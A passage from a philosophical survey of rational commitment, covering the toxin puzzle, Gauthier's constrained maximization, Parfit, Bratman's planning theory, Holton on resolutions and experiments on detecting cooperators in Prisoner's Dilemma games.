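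Some sensible assurances also fail the test. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer who returns his neighbour's help ends up with 8 if he is lucky, which has an 80% chance, and 0 if he isn't. In advance, the bargain is worth 6.4 to him, more than the 5 he would get alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word gives him 0 when he could have had 5 by never giving it, so he shouldn't keep it. His neighbour can work this out. She gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. Since he will return her help only if he is lucky, helping him is worth 8 to her on average, less than the 9 she gets otherwise, so she doesn't help.

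To fix this, Gauthier applies the test to whole policies. Suppose the farmer makes this bargain with ten strangers who will never hear of one another, and has bad luck twice. If he keeps every assurance, he ends up with 64, compared with 50 if he had given none, so he has reason to keep the unlucky ones too. Some threats become rational in the same way. A firm may gain enough from a policy of retaliating against price cuts to cover the occasions when retaliating is expensive. But no such policy can include a threat that would ruin whoever carried it out, because the loss would exceed everything the policy had gained. Gauthier admits that a rational person will therefore sometimes be unable to make a threat that would have saved her from serious misfortune.

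A defender of separability will ask why the farmer should care about the 5. When he decides whether to return the help, he can have 8 or 10, but no longer 5. Gauthier acknowledges that the comparison may involve an unavailable outcome, but he uses it to check whether the commitment has benefited the agent. That check gives the farmer a reason to help only if the premise already holds for beneficial commitments.

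### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit agreed that being trustworthy can benefit a person, but he denied that this makes it rational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for that person. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), he imagines that his car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver would take him home for a reward, which he could pay only on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows he wouldn't pay once he was home, so he can't decide to pay, and he spends the night in the desert. If his aim is that his own life go as well as possible, he has good reason to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him. Parfit thinks it is consistent to add that such a person acts irrationally, by the standard of self-interest, each time he keeps one of these promises.

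His best-known example is an armed robbery. A man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open the safe where he keeps his gold, or the children will die. The police are fifteen minutes away. The owner expects the robber to shoot them all even if he obeys, so that nobody can describe the getaway car. He has a drug that makes people irrational for a short time, and he takes it. He reels about the room, telling the robber to go ahead and kill the children because he loves them. Threats are now useless against him, and the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit holds that what the owner does under its influence is not. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people do something similar without noticing. Someone offered the toxin deal might half believe that taking the money and not drinking would bring bad luck, and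 that fear could help her form the intention.)

Gauthier replied that the owner's ravings are rational because they convince the robber. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) therefore changes the story. The robber now watches the owner take the drug and knows what it does, so the ravings achieve nothing. The owner beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If every act that comes from a useful disposition is rational, these acts are rational too.

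Gauthier's 1994 theory, which Parfit did not take into account, allows a better answer. In it Gauthier assesses ways of deliberating, and the owner in his drugged frenzy isn't deliberating. The owner also never committed himself to burning anything. The farmer does deliberate, and he treats the assurance he gave as a reason.

Parfit also makes a more general objection, which doesn't depend on the drug, that the belief that an act is rational can be useful but false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false. The farmer benefits from being someone who will return help, and for Parfit, actually returning it is only an unwelcome side effect. Gauthier can reply that he never inferred truth from usefulness, because he thinks single acts have no standard of their own in the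 way that beliefs have truth. The argument then returns to the comparison between action and belief, on which he and Verbeek disagreed.

Parfit has another objection, which I find harder to answer on Gauthier's behalf... 

One of Parfit's objections to Gauthier concerns how long a commitment should last. Two men live on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other serves him. The second man makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which keeps him free until the first carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved the second man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed. If past benefits count, his disposition has still left him better off than he would have been without it, so on Gauthier's view he should refuse and die. Gauthier could avoid this by counting only future benefits. But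 then a farmer who promised to help his neighbour in return for help with his own harvest has nothing more to gain from being trustworthy once his crops are in, and may as well break his promise. Parfit grants that repaying a past benefit has some appeal where promises are concerned, but Gauthier would need to explain why past benefits count there and not on the island.

### Levy's two objections

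Levy rejects two arguments for the premise. The first is that an intention is a promise to yourself, which you ought to keep. Levy objects that a promise you make to yourself for money creates no moral duty, since nobody suffers if you break it. At most, you have a practical obligation to look after your own interests, and by the afternoon not drinking serves those better. Someone who took pride in never going back on her decisions would have a reason to drink, but that reason would come from her pride rather than from the premise.

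The second argument, Gauthier's, relies on the claim that intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither. Levy accepts this but denies that it follows that drinking is better than not drinking. The plan is rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative plan. By the same standard, we should compare the act with the alternative act, and leaving the vial alone has the better outcome. Levy finds no argument in Gauthier for judging the act by its place in the plan when the plan itself is judged by its outcome.

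A defender of Gauthier can reply that people often reason this way. A driver may stop at a red light on an empty road because the rule saves lives, although stopping there saves nobody. Levy himself likens Gauthier's view to rule-utilitarianism, on which consequences justify rules and rules justify acts. That view is consistent, so Levy has shown only that the benefits of following plans don't establish the premise, not that it is false. Those benefits are most of what McClennen and Gauthier offer in support of it.

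### Whether anyone could form the intention

*Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) gives an odd counterexample to Kavka's claim that we can't intend to do what we will have no reason to do. A curse makes Ted drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he does so intentionally. His intentions last until he has a sufficient reason to drop them. Ted can win the million for intending to drink because he will drink anyway, and so will have no reason to change his mind. Yet he will have no good reason to drink either. Mele concludes that the rest of us fail because we are convinced that we won't even try to drink.

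Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, offers a deeper explanation based on the difference between reasons that justify an act and motives that merely explain it. A criminal's motive, for example, can explain a terrible crime without justifying it. Rudy-Hiller argues that a person can't intend an act if she believes she will have no motive for it. Most people expect to have no motive to drink the toxin, but Ted will have one because his intention to drink will itself move him.

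This diagnosis leaves some room for resolute choosers. Rudy-Hiller allows that ordinary people sometimes do a thing merely because they have decided to, out of sheer wilfulness. If you knew you were like that, you could expect to have a motive for drinking the toxin, and his principle wouldn't rule out your winning the money. But a motive is not a justification, and Parfit would say that you still had no good reason to drink, even after winning the money.

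The premise therefore matters most to people who do only what they think they have good reason to do. If it is false, such a person cannot sincerely commit herself when she sees that keeping her word will leave her worse off and that nobody will enforce it, so she fails before any temptation arises. Enforcement would let her be sincere now by giving her a reason to keep her word later. Without it, she can try to change her motives. Parfit mentions forming habits, changing one's work, reading certain books and having children. But if she still thinks that keeping such a promise is irrational, she has a reason to undo the change as soon as it has served its purpose. A farmer who had made himself trustworthy to get help with his harvest would want to lose that trait by the following week, when his neighbour's crops were ripe and he had to help in return.

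## Bratman's planning theory

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, would not drink the toxin, but he thinks having a plan can make it rational to do what one would not choose from scratch. His theory starts from the everyday usefulness of planning. He set it out in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* and refined it in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992).

### What an intention adds to belief and desire

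Bratman gives two reasons why people don't decide everything at the moment of action, though in principle they could. First, deliberation takes time and attention, and people are often short of both when they have to act, so it helps if they can rely on earlier deliberation. Second, they need to coordinate with other people and with themselves at other times. Bratman (1999) says in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* that this requires them to be able to predict what they will do.

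A common view in philosophy reduces intentions to desires and beliefs. On this view, someone who raises an arm intending to stop a cab wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will get one. Bratman thinks the reduction fails for intentions about the future. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab and a bus, which he compares for speed, convenience and cost. He chooses between them based on his desires and beliefs, but his earlier plans set the problem and limited the options he could consider.

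Intentions constrain a person in ways that desires don't. A person can rationally want to be in two cities on Sunday evening, but can't rationally intend to be in both. Someone who intends to do something must also settle on the means in good time, will normally do it when the time comes, and will not keep reconsidering it. Bratman says that intentions provide "framework reasons", which shape deliberation but get their force from how well planning serves a person's rational desires overall.

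### Habits of not reconsidering

A plan is of little use to someone who rethinks it every hour, but sometimes a person ought to reconsider when circumstances change. Suppose you have decided to go to the theater instead of a piano concert. If the theater has burned down, you have to reconsider, because you can't rationally intend what you believe is impossible. If you hear that the play is even better than you thought, you don't need to. The harder cases lie in between, such as when the tickets cost more than you expected or a string quartet is playing nearby.

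Bratman asks what would happen if you did reconsider. You might still choose the play. Or you might switch to the quartet but gain less than you lose by rethinking, because you had arranged dinner and a lift home around the play. Suppose the quartet is worth 3 more to you than the play, and you would lose 5 by rethinking the evening. You do better to go to the play without reconsidering, even though you would have picked the quartet if you had started from scratch. If the quartet is worth 10 more, you should reconsider.

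Nobody can do this calculation every time, since working out whether to reconsider is itself a kind of deliberation. People mostly rely on habits, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they help people get what they want in the long run, including the benefits of being predictable. If you rarely cancel lunch, your friends will go out of their way to meet you. An author who doesn't reconsider writing a book at every difficulty can justify the sacrifices of the first year. If you had good reason to form an intention and your habits are good enough by this standard, Bratman considers it reasonable to act on the intention, even on an evening when you would have done better to switch.

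### Where Bratman stops short of McClennen

Bratman's theory justifies habits by their results, and justifies acts by the habits behind them, so it faces an objection that J. J. C. Smart made against rule-utilitarianism. Suppose good consequences justify a rule of keeping promises, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would have better consequences. Smart called keeping the promise anyway "superstitious rule-worship." Bratman avoids the objection by letting habits settle whether to reconsider only when it isn't obvious that reconsidering would be better. When it is obvious, and you have no special reason to distrust your judgment, his theory requires you to reconsider.

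McClennen thought that Bratman's premises supported a stronger conclusion. If the benefits of coordinating with oneself can justify a habit of sticking to plans, the toxin puzzle is a coordination problem of this kind, between the person at midnight and the same person the next afternoon, and a policy of sticking to plans wins the million dollars. Bratman agrees that coordination has benefits beyond saving time, but he rejects the last step because by the afternoon it is obvious that drinking is pointless. Someone who drank anyway would have to believe both that only results justify her policy and that she should follow it despite an overwhelming case, based on results, against doing so.

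Bratman makes an exception for an engineer designing an artificial planner with limited resources. The engineer can install whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run, and Bratman allows that in some situations this may be McClennen's. The engineer has to justify the policy but doesn't have to carry out the act. This is a large concession, because it means Bratman objects to resolute choice on the grounds that a person who reflects on her reasons could not accept it at the moment of action, not that it has worse results.

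### The no-regret condition

The limit on habits causes trouble when Bratman turns to temptation. Suppose a pianist performs every evening after dinner. A second glass of wine spoils his playing, so he has a policy of stopping at one. But during dinner, he ranks a second glass tonight above stopping. By his ranking at that moment, he would obviously do better to drink. Habits of not reconsidering can't help him once he has started to think about it. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) describes a diner who wants to work after the meal.

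In 1999 Bratman proposed looking past the moment of choice to the end of the plan. His no-regret condition has two parts, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) lists in a set of lecture notes:

1. If the agent kept to the plan, then at plan's end he would be glad that he had.
2. If he dropped it, then at plan's end he would regret it.

An agent who meets both parts can rationally keep to the plan even though he now ranks another option higher. The pianist's plan ends some time after the performance. By then, he will be glad if he stopped at one glass and played well, and he will wish he hadn't had the second if he drank it and played badly. He therefore meets both parts and can rationally refuse the second glass.

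In the toxin case, if you formed the intention, received the money and then drank, you would regret drinking, because it made you ill and you would have had the money anyway. If you left the vial alone instead, you would be rich and healthy and regret nothing, so drinking fails both parts of the test. You could have foreseen this at midnight, which on Bratman's view is why you can't form the intention in the first place. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, compares this with a case where the billionaire pays you for drinking the toxin instead of for intending to. In that case, you could strengthen your resolve by reminding yourself that you won't regret drinking afterward.

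The regret must be about the decision, judged by what the agent knew when he made it. If the pianist stops at one glass and then finds the concert hall has flooded, he may be sorry he didn't drink more wine, but he doesn't have to think he decided badly.

| View | Pianist offered a second glass | Toxin, once the money is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sophistication | Drinks it | Leaves it |
| Pure resolution | Refuses it | Drinks it |
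| Bratman | Refuses it | Leaves it |

On all three views, a person can rationally plan to do something only if she expects it to be rational when the time comes. Under pure sophistication, the pianist cannot rationally use willpower, because at dinner he prefers the wine. The MIT notes object that pure resolution gives too little weight to a person's agency at the time of action and treats her like a machine locked into its plan.

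Bratman argues that later regret counts against what the pianist wants now because people who plan normally identify with how they will see things when the plan is over. A present ranking usually overrides an earlier policy, and denying this would be "policy worship," but the pianist's knowledge that he will regret acting on the ranking undermines its authority to guide him. Bratman also argues that the policy has a better claim than the craving to represent where the pianist stands, because it organizes his thought and action over many evenings while the craving concerns only this one.

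The condition helps much less with promises to other people. Gauthier's farmer, once in Florida, will be glad that he didn't spend a week harvesting his neighbor's crops. Unless he already cares about her or about keeping his word, he fails the condition, just as the toxin drinker does. If he does care, he meets it, but his concern already gives him a reason to help. The condition also doesn't support keeping a plan when someone's values change so much that he never regrets dropping it.

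### Governing oneself over time

In later essays such as "Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint" (2014), collected in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman looked to self-governance for a deeper basis for the stability of plans. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, written for the collection, Bratman (2017) describes someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that once she is there she will think it better to drink heavily. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against her judgment at the time, which looks like a failure to govern herself, yet most people would call such willpower a central example of self-governance. If she drinks heavily, she breaks the connection between her plans and her actions.

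Bratman's solution is that people who govern their own lives over time care about doing so, perhaps without ever saying so. Keeping the resolution serves that end, which counts in favor of one drink. Suppose, using invented figures, that at the party heavy drinking is worth 6 to her and one drink is worth 4. If governing her life over time adds 3 to keeping her resolution, one drink is worth 7 and her judgment shifts back in its favor. She can then stop at one without acting against what she thinks best. If it adds only 1, she still judges heavy drinking better. (Bratman doesn't treat the end as a simple sum.) There may therefore be rational pressure to bring a present preference into line with a plan, but other concerns can outweigh it. Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, calls this a "modest plan conservatism".

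Bratman wants this end to be more than a taste for mental tidiness, so he compares it with acting together. When two people do something together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and they fit their detailed plans to each other. If a job candidate decides in the morning how to answer a difficult question, then fills in the details and follows through that evening, her morning and evening selves are related in a similar way. Her evening self can't influence her morning self, but generations of medieval cathedral builders worked together even though the later ones couldn't influence the earlier ones. McClennen had described a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman objects that the earlier self is gone when the later one acts, and so can't respond if the later one breaks the bargain.

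The same end gives people some reason not to switch back and forth when nothing tempts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from John Broome, in which Abraham must choose between obeying God's command to sacrifice his son and saving him. Suppose neither option is better, but they are not equally good. Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain, and he could reasonably turn back at the foot of it. But turning back there is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust.

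The toxin case again raises a problem, since drinking the toxin would also connect a person's actions with her earlier plan. Bratman can't simply say that the illness matters more than self-governance, because he has allowed self-governance to outweigh the pleasure of drinking at the party. He appeals instead to regret. The plan extends to the time when she looks back on it, so if she drinks the toxin, she acts together with her midnight self but not with the later self who regrets drinking it.

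In *On self-governance over time* (2021), Sergio Tenenbaum grants that governing oneself at a single time can support requirements such as taking the means to one's ends, but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can do what Bratman needs. Another difficulty is that the pressure applies only to people who already care about governing their lives over time. A critic could also say that the partygoer whose judgment shifts back is just doing what she now most wants, as Machina's version of Ruth was when she kept to her gamble with nothing to resist.

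### Whether an intention can create a reason

If merely intending to do something gave you a reason to do it, you could create a reason for any foolish act by deciding on it. Bratman calls this bootstrapping and agrees that it is unacceptable. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Richard Holton gives an example in which it seems to happen anyway. A young, fit smoker has good reason to give up soon, but no particular reason to give up today. If she has resolved to stop next week, she might as well enjoy this morning's cigarette, but if the only difference is that she has resolved to stop today, smoking it seems unreasonable.

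Bratman replies that the pianist's policy puts the burden of proof on the case for changing it, rather than adding weight to the case against the wine. A present preference normally meets that burden, but it may not if the pianist knows he will regret acting on it.

Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, also denies that an intention gives a reason for the act. He holds that it requires a person's states of mind to be consistent. Someone who intends to rob a bank, and believes he needs a car for it, is required to intend to get a car. But he has no reason to get one if he has no reason to rob the bank. Broome thinks people must act on their intentions unless they repudiate them, which they can do without any reason. The pianist therefore breaks a requirement if he drinks while still intending not to, but not if he drops the policy first. As a theory of commitment, this offers very little.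 Bratman can accept that intentions are not reasons and still say that a person who drops them for no reason governs her life less well.

### Expected regret and self-trust

Edward Hinchman accepts that a person who forms an intention must look ahead to possible regret, but he thinks Bratman picks out the wrong regret. In his counterexample, you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents. You still love them, so you plan to spend a week showing them that you do. You expect to regret that week for the rest of your life, yet you can form the intention and keep to it, although Bratman's condition implies that you can't.

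Bratman could exclude regrets that come from a change in outlook. Hinchman answers that people sometimes ought to take such changes into account, for example when they foresee how their attitudes will change through the ordinary stages of life. He proposes that the relevant later self is one you project as part of the plan, rather than the one you expect to become. That self must not regret having trusted your intention. The toxin drinker fails because she can't imagine looking back and making sense of having relied on what she intended at midnight.

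Hinchman's *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* also explains how an intention differs from Ulysses's ropes. Someone who forms an intention expects her later self to accept its influence as reasonable, not just to be unable to escape it. Hinchman's account handles the cult case better than Bratman's, but it provides a weaker check. A fanatic can easily imagine a future self who is proud to have trusted his earlier self, whereas the regret he can actually expect might make him hesitate.

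### Temptation without plans

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that the ordinary principle of taking the means to one's ends can deal with some of these cases, without a special rule about plans. They discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a woman wears a device that gives her an electric shock, at first too weak to feel. Each time she turns it up one setting she gets $100,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so it always seems sensible to take the money. But the highest settings are agony, and once there she would gladly give back all the money to be free of the pain.

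Smoking can work in the same way. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, and the smoker thinks the pleasure is worth that risk. Smoking twenty a day for thirty years comes to 219,000 cigarettes and a cancer risk of about 89%. But the next cigarette is never more dangerous than the first, so the smoker always judges one more to be worth the risk.

Tenenbaum and Raffman call aims such as staying healthy "vague projects", because nobody completes them at any definite moment. A person with such an aim has to pursue it through her choices as a whole. The woman with the device must stop at some setting, even if there is no particular setting at which she must stop. If she ends up in agony, she has failed to pursue an end she had all along, so she can be at fault even if she never made a plan.

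Elson, replying to Tenenbaum and Raffman, argues that their case fails if the puzzle is just a form of the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. He thinks they have not ruled this out. White (2017) finds their solution incomplete and brings plans back in a different form. He would judge the woman's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for her to adopt, whether or not she adopted one.

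The pianist's case is different because a single extra glass is enough to spoil his playing. Tenenbaum and Raffman's view applies better to someone who loses a career to thousands of small indulgences. Even then, a plan can help by setting a limit on indulgences that the project itself doesn't set.

### Refusing to reopen the question

The discussion so far has assumed that the pianist judges correctly how the wine will affect his playing. Holton thinks that temptation often changes people's judgment along with their desires. With the bottle in front of him, the pianist may come to believe that a second glass won't hurt his playing. If he reconsiders, he will rely on a judgment that temptation has already swayed. Bales and Handfield (2021) point out that drinking then looks rational given his current beliefs and desires but irrational given his resolution, and that such shifts in judgment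 are common enough to threaten the authority of resolutions in general.

Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand desires the person expects to have. Weakness of will is unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of those desires. A man who thinks he ought to give up meat but has never intended to is inconsistent, though not weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he kept vowing to give it up and kept ordering steak. On this account, willpower works mainly by stopping people from reconsidering their resolutions.

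Holton answers the bootstrapping objection by arguing that the smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question, rather than a reason not to smoke. If she does reopen it, the resolution becomes one consideration among many and may be outweighed. Holton imagines a world in which a god punishes every correct long division. People there could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would make them irrational, or they could avoid long division whenever possible, which would be a nuisance but perfectly rational. He likens refusing to reconsider to avoiding long division.

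Refusing to reconsider can become stubbornness. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one. He ought to drink, because his reason for the resolution was trivial and his desire to break it is now strong and justified. In other cases, much depends on what prompts the person to reconsider. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler describes a writer who has set aside a morning to work on a paper, and who has good reason to drop the plan for a family emergency but not for a World Cup match. In practice, good and bad reasons are harder to tell apart, because people who want to give in are good at finding what look like new reasons.

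Holton's distinction also applies to the toxin case. If you reconsider once you have the money, it is rational not to drink, but it is less clear whether you should reconsider. The intention has served its purpose, yet the wish to avoid being ill is what you resolved to withstand. Because the offer is a one-off, nobody would have developed a habit for dealing with it. Holton thinks that if food and shelter regularly went to people who intended to suffer pointlessly later, parents would raise their children never to reconsider such intentions, and the children would not be irrational.

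Critics doubt that refusing to reconsider can do so much. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) explains that Holton, in his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, with the second protecting the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the objection that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that any reasons behind the second intention will be too weak to counter them. Bratman adds that people often reconsider a resolution and keep it anyway, and he thinks an account of willpower should cover these cases too. Schwenkler describes the opposite case, a writer who never reconsiders the decision to work but spends the morning fetching coffee, answering email and reformatting a bibliography, and by noon has written almost nothing.

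Holton extends his account to agreements, where the no-regret condition didn't help the farmer. The farmer could get his neighbor's help if she recognized that he had a settled tendency not to reconsider agreements. Holton thinks people also morally ought to have this tendency, and should return a favor without first working out whether to. But the tendency protects the neighbor only as long as the farmer doesn't ask himself what he would gain by staying at home. It will be harder for him to avoid that question the more time he has to think and the more people around him would profit if he broke his word.

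## Gauthier's constrained maximization

Holton's farmer keeps his word as long as he never asks what he would gain by breaking it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave that question to a character he called the Fool. The Fool admits that people make covenants, agreements that at least one side has to carry out later, and that they call it unjust to break one. But he asks why he should keep a covenant when he would gain by breaking it. The question is hardest to answer when the other side has already done its part.

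Hobbes replied that people who unite for peace and defense will not accept a member who thinks it reasonable to break covenants, unless they misjudge him. He can't count on being misjudged, so he risks having to fend for himself. This is a good reply to a Fool who announces his opinions, but a weaker one to a Fool who keeps quiet and cheats once, when nobody will find out. Hobbes's main safeguard was a sovereign with the power to punish.

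Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to answer Hobbes's Fool without relying on a sovereign. Gauthier thought enforcement was second best because policing agreements uses up part of what people gain from them. He also made Hobbes's reply about character rather than single breaches. The Fool loses out because other people can tell he is disposed to cheat, even if he never gets the chance.

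### The two dispositions

A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the best expected result for herself. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when breaking them would benefit her more. She cooperates only if the arrangement would be fair and close to the best available for everyone, and only if she expects to do better than she would without any cooperation. With someone she knows to be a cheat, she acts as a straightforward maximizer.

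Gauthier measures fairness by the proportion of their largest possible gain that each party gives up. Suppose two partners share a $600 grant whose rules cap the second partner's share at $200. The first could gain at most $600 and the second at most $200. If they split the money $450 to $150, each gives up a quarter of that maximum. This division satisfies Gauthier's principle because any other would make one partner give up a larger proportion.

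A constrained maximizer also differs from a straightforward maximizer who thinks ahead. McClennen compares them in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two people repeat a known number of times. Both might begin by cooperating and then copy whatever their partner did last. In the final round, when there is no future cooperation left to protect, a straightforward maximizer will break the agreement, while a constrained one will keep it if she thinks her partner is constrained too. Gauthier assumes that neither player cares about the other's welfare, because he wanted an argument that would work on people who don't.

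### When everyone can see

Gauthier puts the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a scale from 0 to 1. Cheating someone who cooperates is worth 1, and being cheated is worth 0. He calls the value of mutual cooperation *u''* and the value of mutual non-cooperation *u'*. Suppose these are 2/3 and 1/3.

If people are transparent, so that everyone can see everyone else's disposition, nobody can cheat a constrained maximizer.

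| | Meets a constrained maximizer | Meets a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Straightforward maximizer | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A constrained person never does worse here, and does better whenever she meets another constrained person. The Fool objects that he can get 1 instead of 2/3 by defecting if his partner is going to cooperate anyway, but a transparent partner cooperates only if she sees that he is constrained. As McClennen puts it, the constrained maximizer benefits from the opportunities her disposition brings her, not from the choices she then makes.

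The argument is less secure in larger groups. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, gives a three-person example in which everyone knows that one person, Level, will defect. The other two, Row and Column, get 3 each if they cooperate despite him and 2 each if nobody cooperates, so they are better off cooperating. Level benefits from their restraint even though they know he will show none. Row could not do the same. If he became a straightforward maximizer too, Column would expect only 1 from cooperating alone and would stop, leaving Row with 2 instead of 3. A known defector therefore loses only if the others can exclude him or his defection makes their cooperation collapse. Two neighbors can exclude a third by refusing to help with his harvest, but they can't easily stop him from breathing air that they have paid to clean.

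### When people can only partly tell

Real people are not transparent. Gauthier calls them translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Constrained maximizers will then sometimes fail to recognize each other and sometimes trust a cheat. Whether constraint still pays depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
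- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one will succeed in cheating her.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Everyone starts from *u'*, the value of an encounter in which nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer meets another one with chance *r*, and they recognize each other with chance *p*. When that happens she gains *u'' − u'*. She meets a straightforward maximizer with chance 1 − *r*, and he cheats her with chance *q*. She then gets 0 and loses the *u'* she would otherwise have had. Her expected payoff is

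*u'* + *rp*(*u''* − *u'*) − (1 − *r*)*qu'*

A straightforward maximizer gains nothing from meeting his own kind. He meets a constrained maximizer with chance *r*, cheats her with chance *q*, and gets 1 instead of *u'* when he succeeds. He expects

*u'* + *rq*(1 − *u'*)

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger than the second. The *u'* at the start of each cancels out, and with payoffs of 1/3 and 2/3 the condition is that *rp*/3 must be greater than (1 − *r*)*q*/3 + 2*rq*/3. Multiplying by 3 and collecting the terms on the right gives *rp* > *q*(1 + *r*). Dividing both sides by *rq* then gives

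*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
| Almost 100% | 2 |

Suppose half the population is constrained and its members recognize each other 80% of the time. If cheats succeed 20% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 4, and a constrained person expects a payoff of 0.43 against 0.40 for a straightforward one. If cheats succeed 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 2.67, and the constrained person expects 0.42 against 0.43 for the straightforward one.

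The table shows that constraint is hard to introduce where it is rare. If only a tenth of people are constrained and they recognize each other 80% of the time, constraint is advantageous only if cheats succeed less than about 7% of the time. The condition is still not easy to meet when nearly everyone is constrained, because a lone cheat then meets a potential victim in every encounter.

The formula leaves out the case where a constrained maximizer trusts another who fails to trust her back and so exploits her by mistake. Franssen adds this case to Gauthier's model in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. With the payoffs used here, such mistakes do constrained maximizers no harm on average, because one gets 1 and the other gets 0, and the average of 1/2 is more than the 1/3 they would have had without cooperating. Counting these mistakes leaves the condition as it was, except that *p*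 becomes the chance that one constrained maximizer trusts another, whether or not the trust is mutual. This version is easier to compare with experiments.

### Looking constrained without being so

The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that Gauthier's argument requires people to be able to fix their own dispositions but unable to hide them. A rational egoist would prefer only to appear constrained because, if he succeeded, he would gain both from other people's cooperation and from cheating them.

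Gauthier replies that constrained maximizers have every reason to get better at spotting cheats, since they benefit from their disposition only if they can. That is true, but cheats have just as much reason to get better at passing as constrained maximizers. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes this as an arms race that may or may not end in a standoff. The economist Robert Frank argued that people will scrutinize others more carefully the more they stand to lose from meeting a cheat. By the same reasoning, cheats will put more effort into deception the more they stand to gain, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma the highest payoff goes to the successful cheat.

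Frank's explanation of why the cheats might not win is that feelings such as sympathy and guilt, which make people cooperate against their material interest, also show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, point out that faking may not stay hard, because a mutation that let defectors give the same signals as easily as cooperators do would spread. The theory of rational choice can't settle whether faking is hard. That depends on how well people can read each other, which psychologists have tried to measure.

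### Strangers predicting each other

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 students who had never met into groups of three and let each group talk for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. A student who defected on a cooperator got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each. The students also predicted what each partner would do, which gave 198 predictions.

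About 74% of the choices were to cooperate. Students were right 81% of the time when they predicted that a partner would cooperate and 57% of the time when they predicted defection. Random predictions of defection would have been right only about 26% of the time, so the students clearly picked up some sign of what their partners would do.

In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined three similar experiments of their own with Frank's and two others. They measured accuracy as an odds ratio, the odds that someone predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that they predict it from a defector. Guessing would give 1. Jeannette Brosig's 2002 experiment, in which people talked in pairs for 10 minutes, gave 2.58. The three new experiments gave 0.90 (no better than guessing), 2.19 and 4.00. The average over all six was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval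 from 1.34 to 3.57.

These figures may slightly overstate people's ability. The new experiment with the best result was also the one that revealed players' decisions, which gave the players more reason to think about their reputations. Without that experiment, the average falls to 1.99. But Sparks and colleagues also left out people who said openly that they would defect, and their partners always believed them. Including these people would have raised the average, although they weren't deceiving their partners.

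Foreknowledge of the game may matter too. Manson and colleagues recruited 105 students for a study of "Small Talk Among Strangers" and told them about the Prisoner's Dilemma only after they had talked for 10 minutes in groups of three. The students cooperated in 66% of their choices and could not predict one another's defections better than chance. Among other students who watched the conversations on video, those who didn't know that a game would follow came closer to beating chance, but they were significantly accurate only about people of the opposite sex.

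All of these people played for a few dollars, but contestants on the British game show *Golden Balls* played for an average of over $20,000. Two contestants talked about the jackpot and then secretly chose to split it or steal it. If both chose to split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, found that 53% of contestants chose to split. But contestants were not noticeably more likely to split when they had reason to expect their opponent to split, whereas a constrained maximizer is supposed to cooperate when expecting cooperation.

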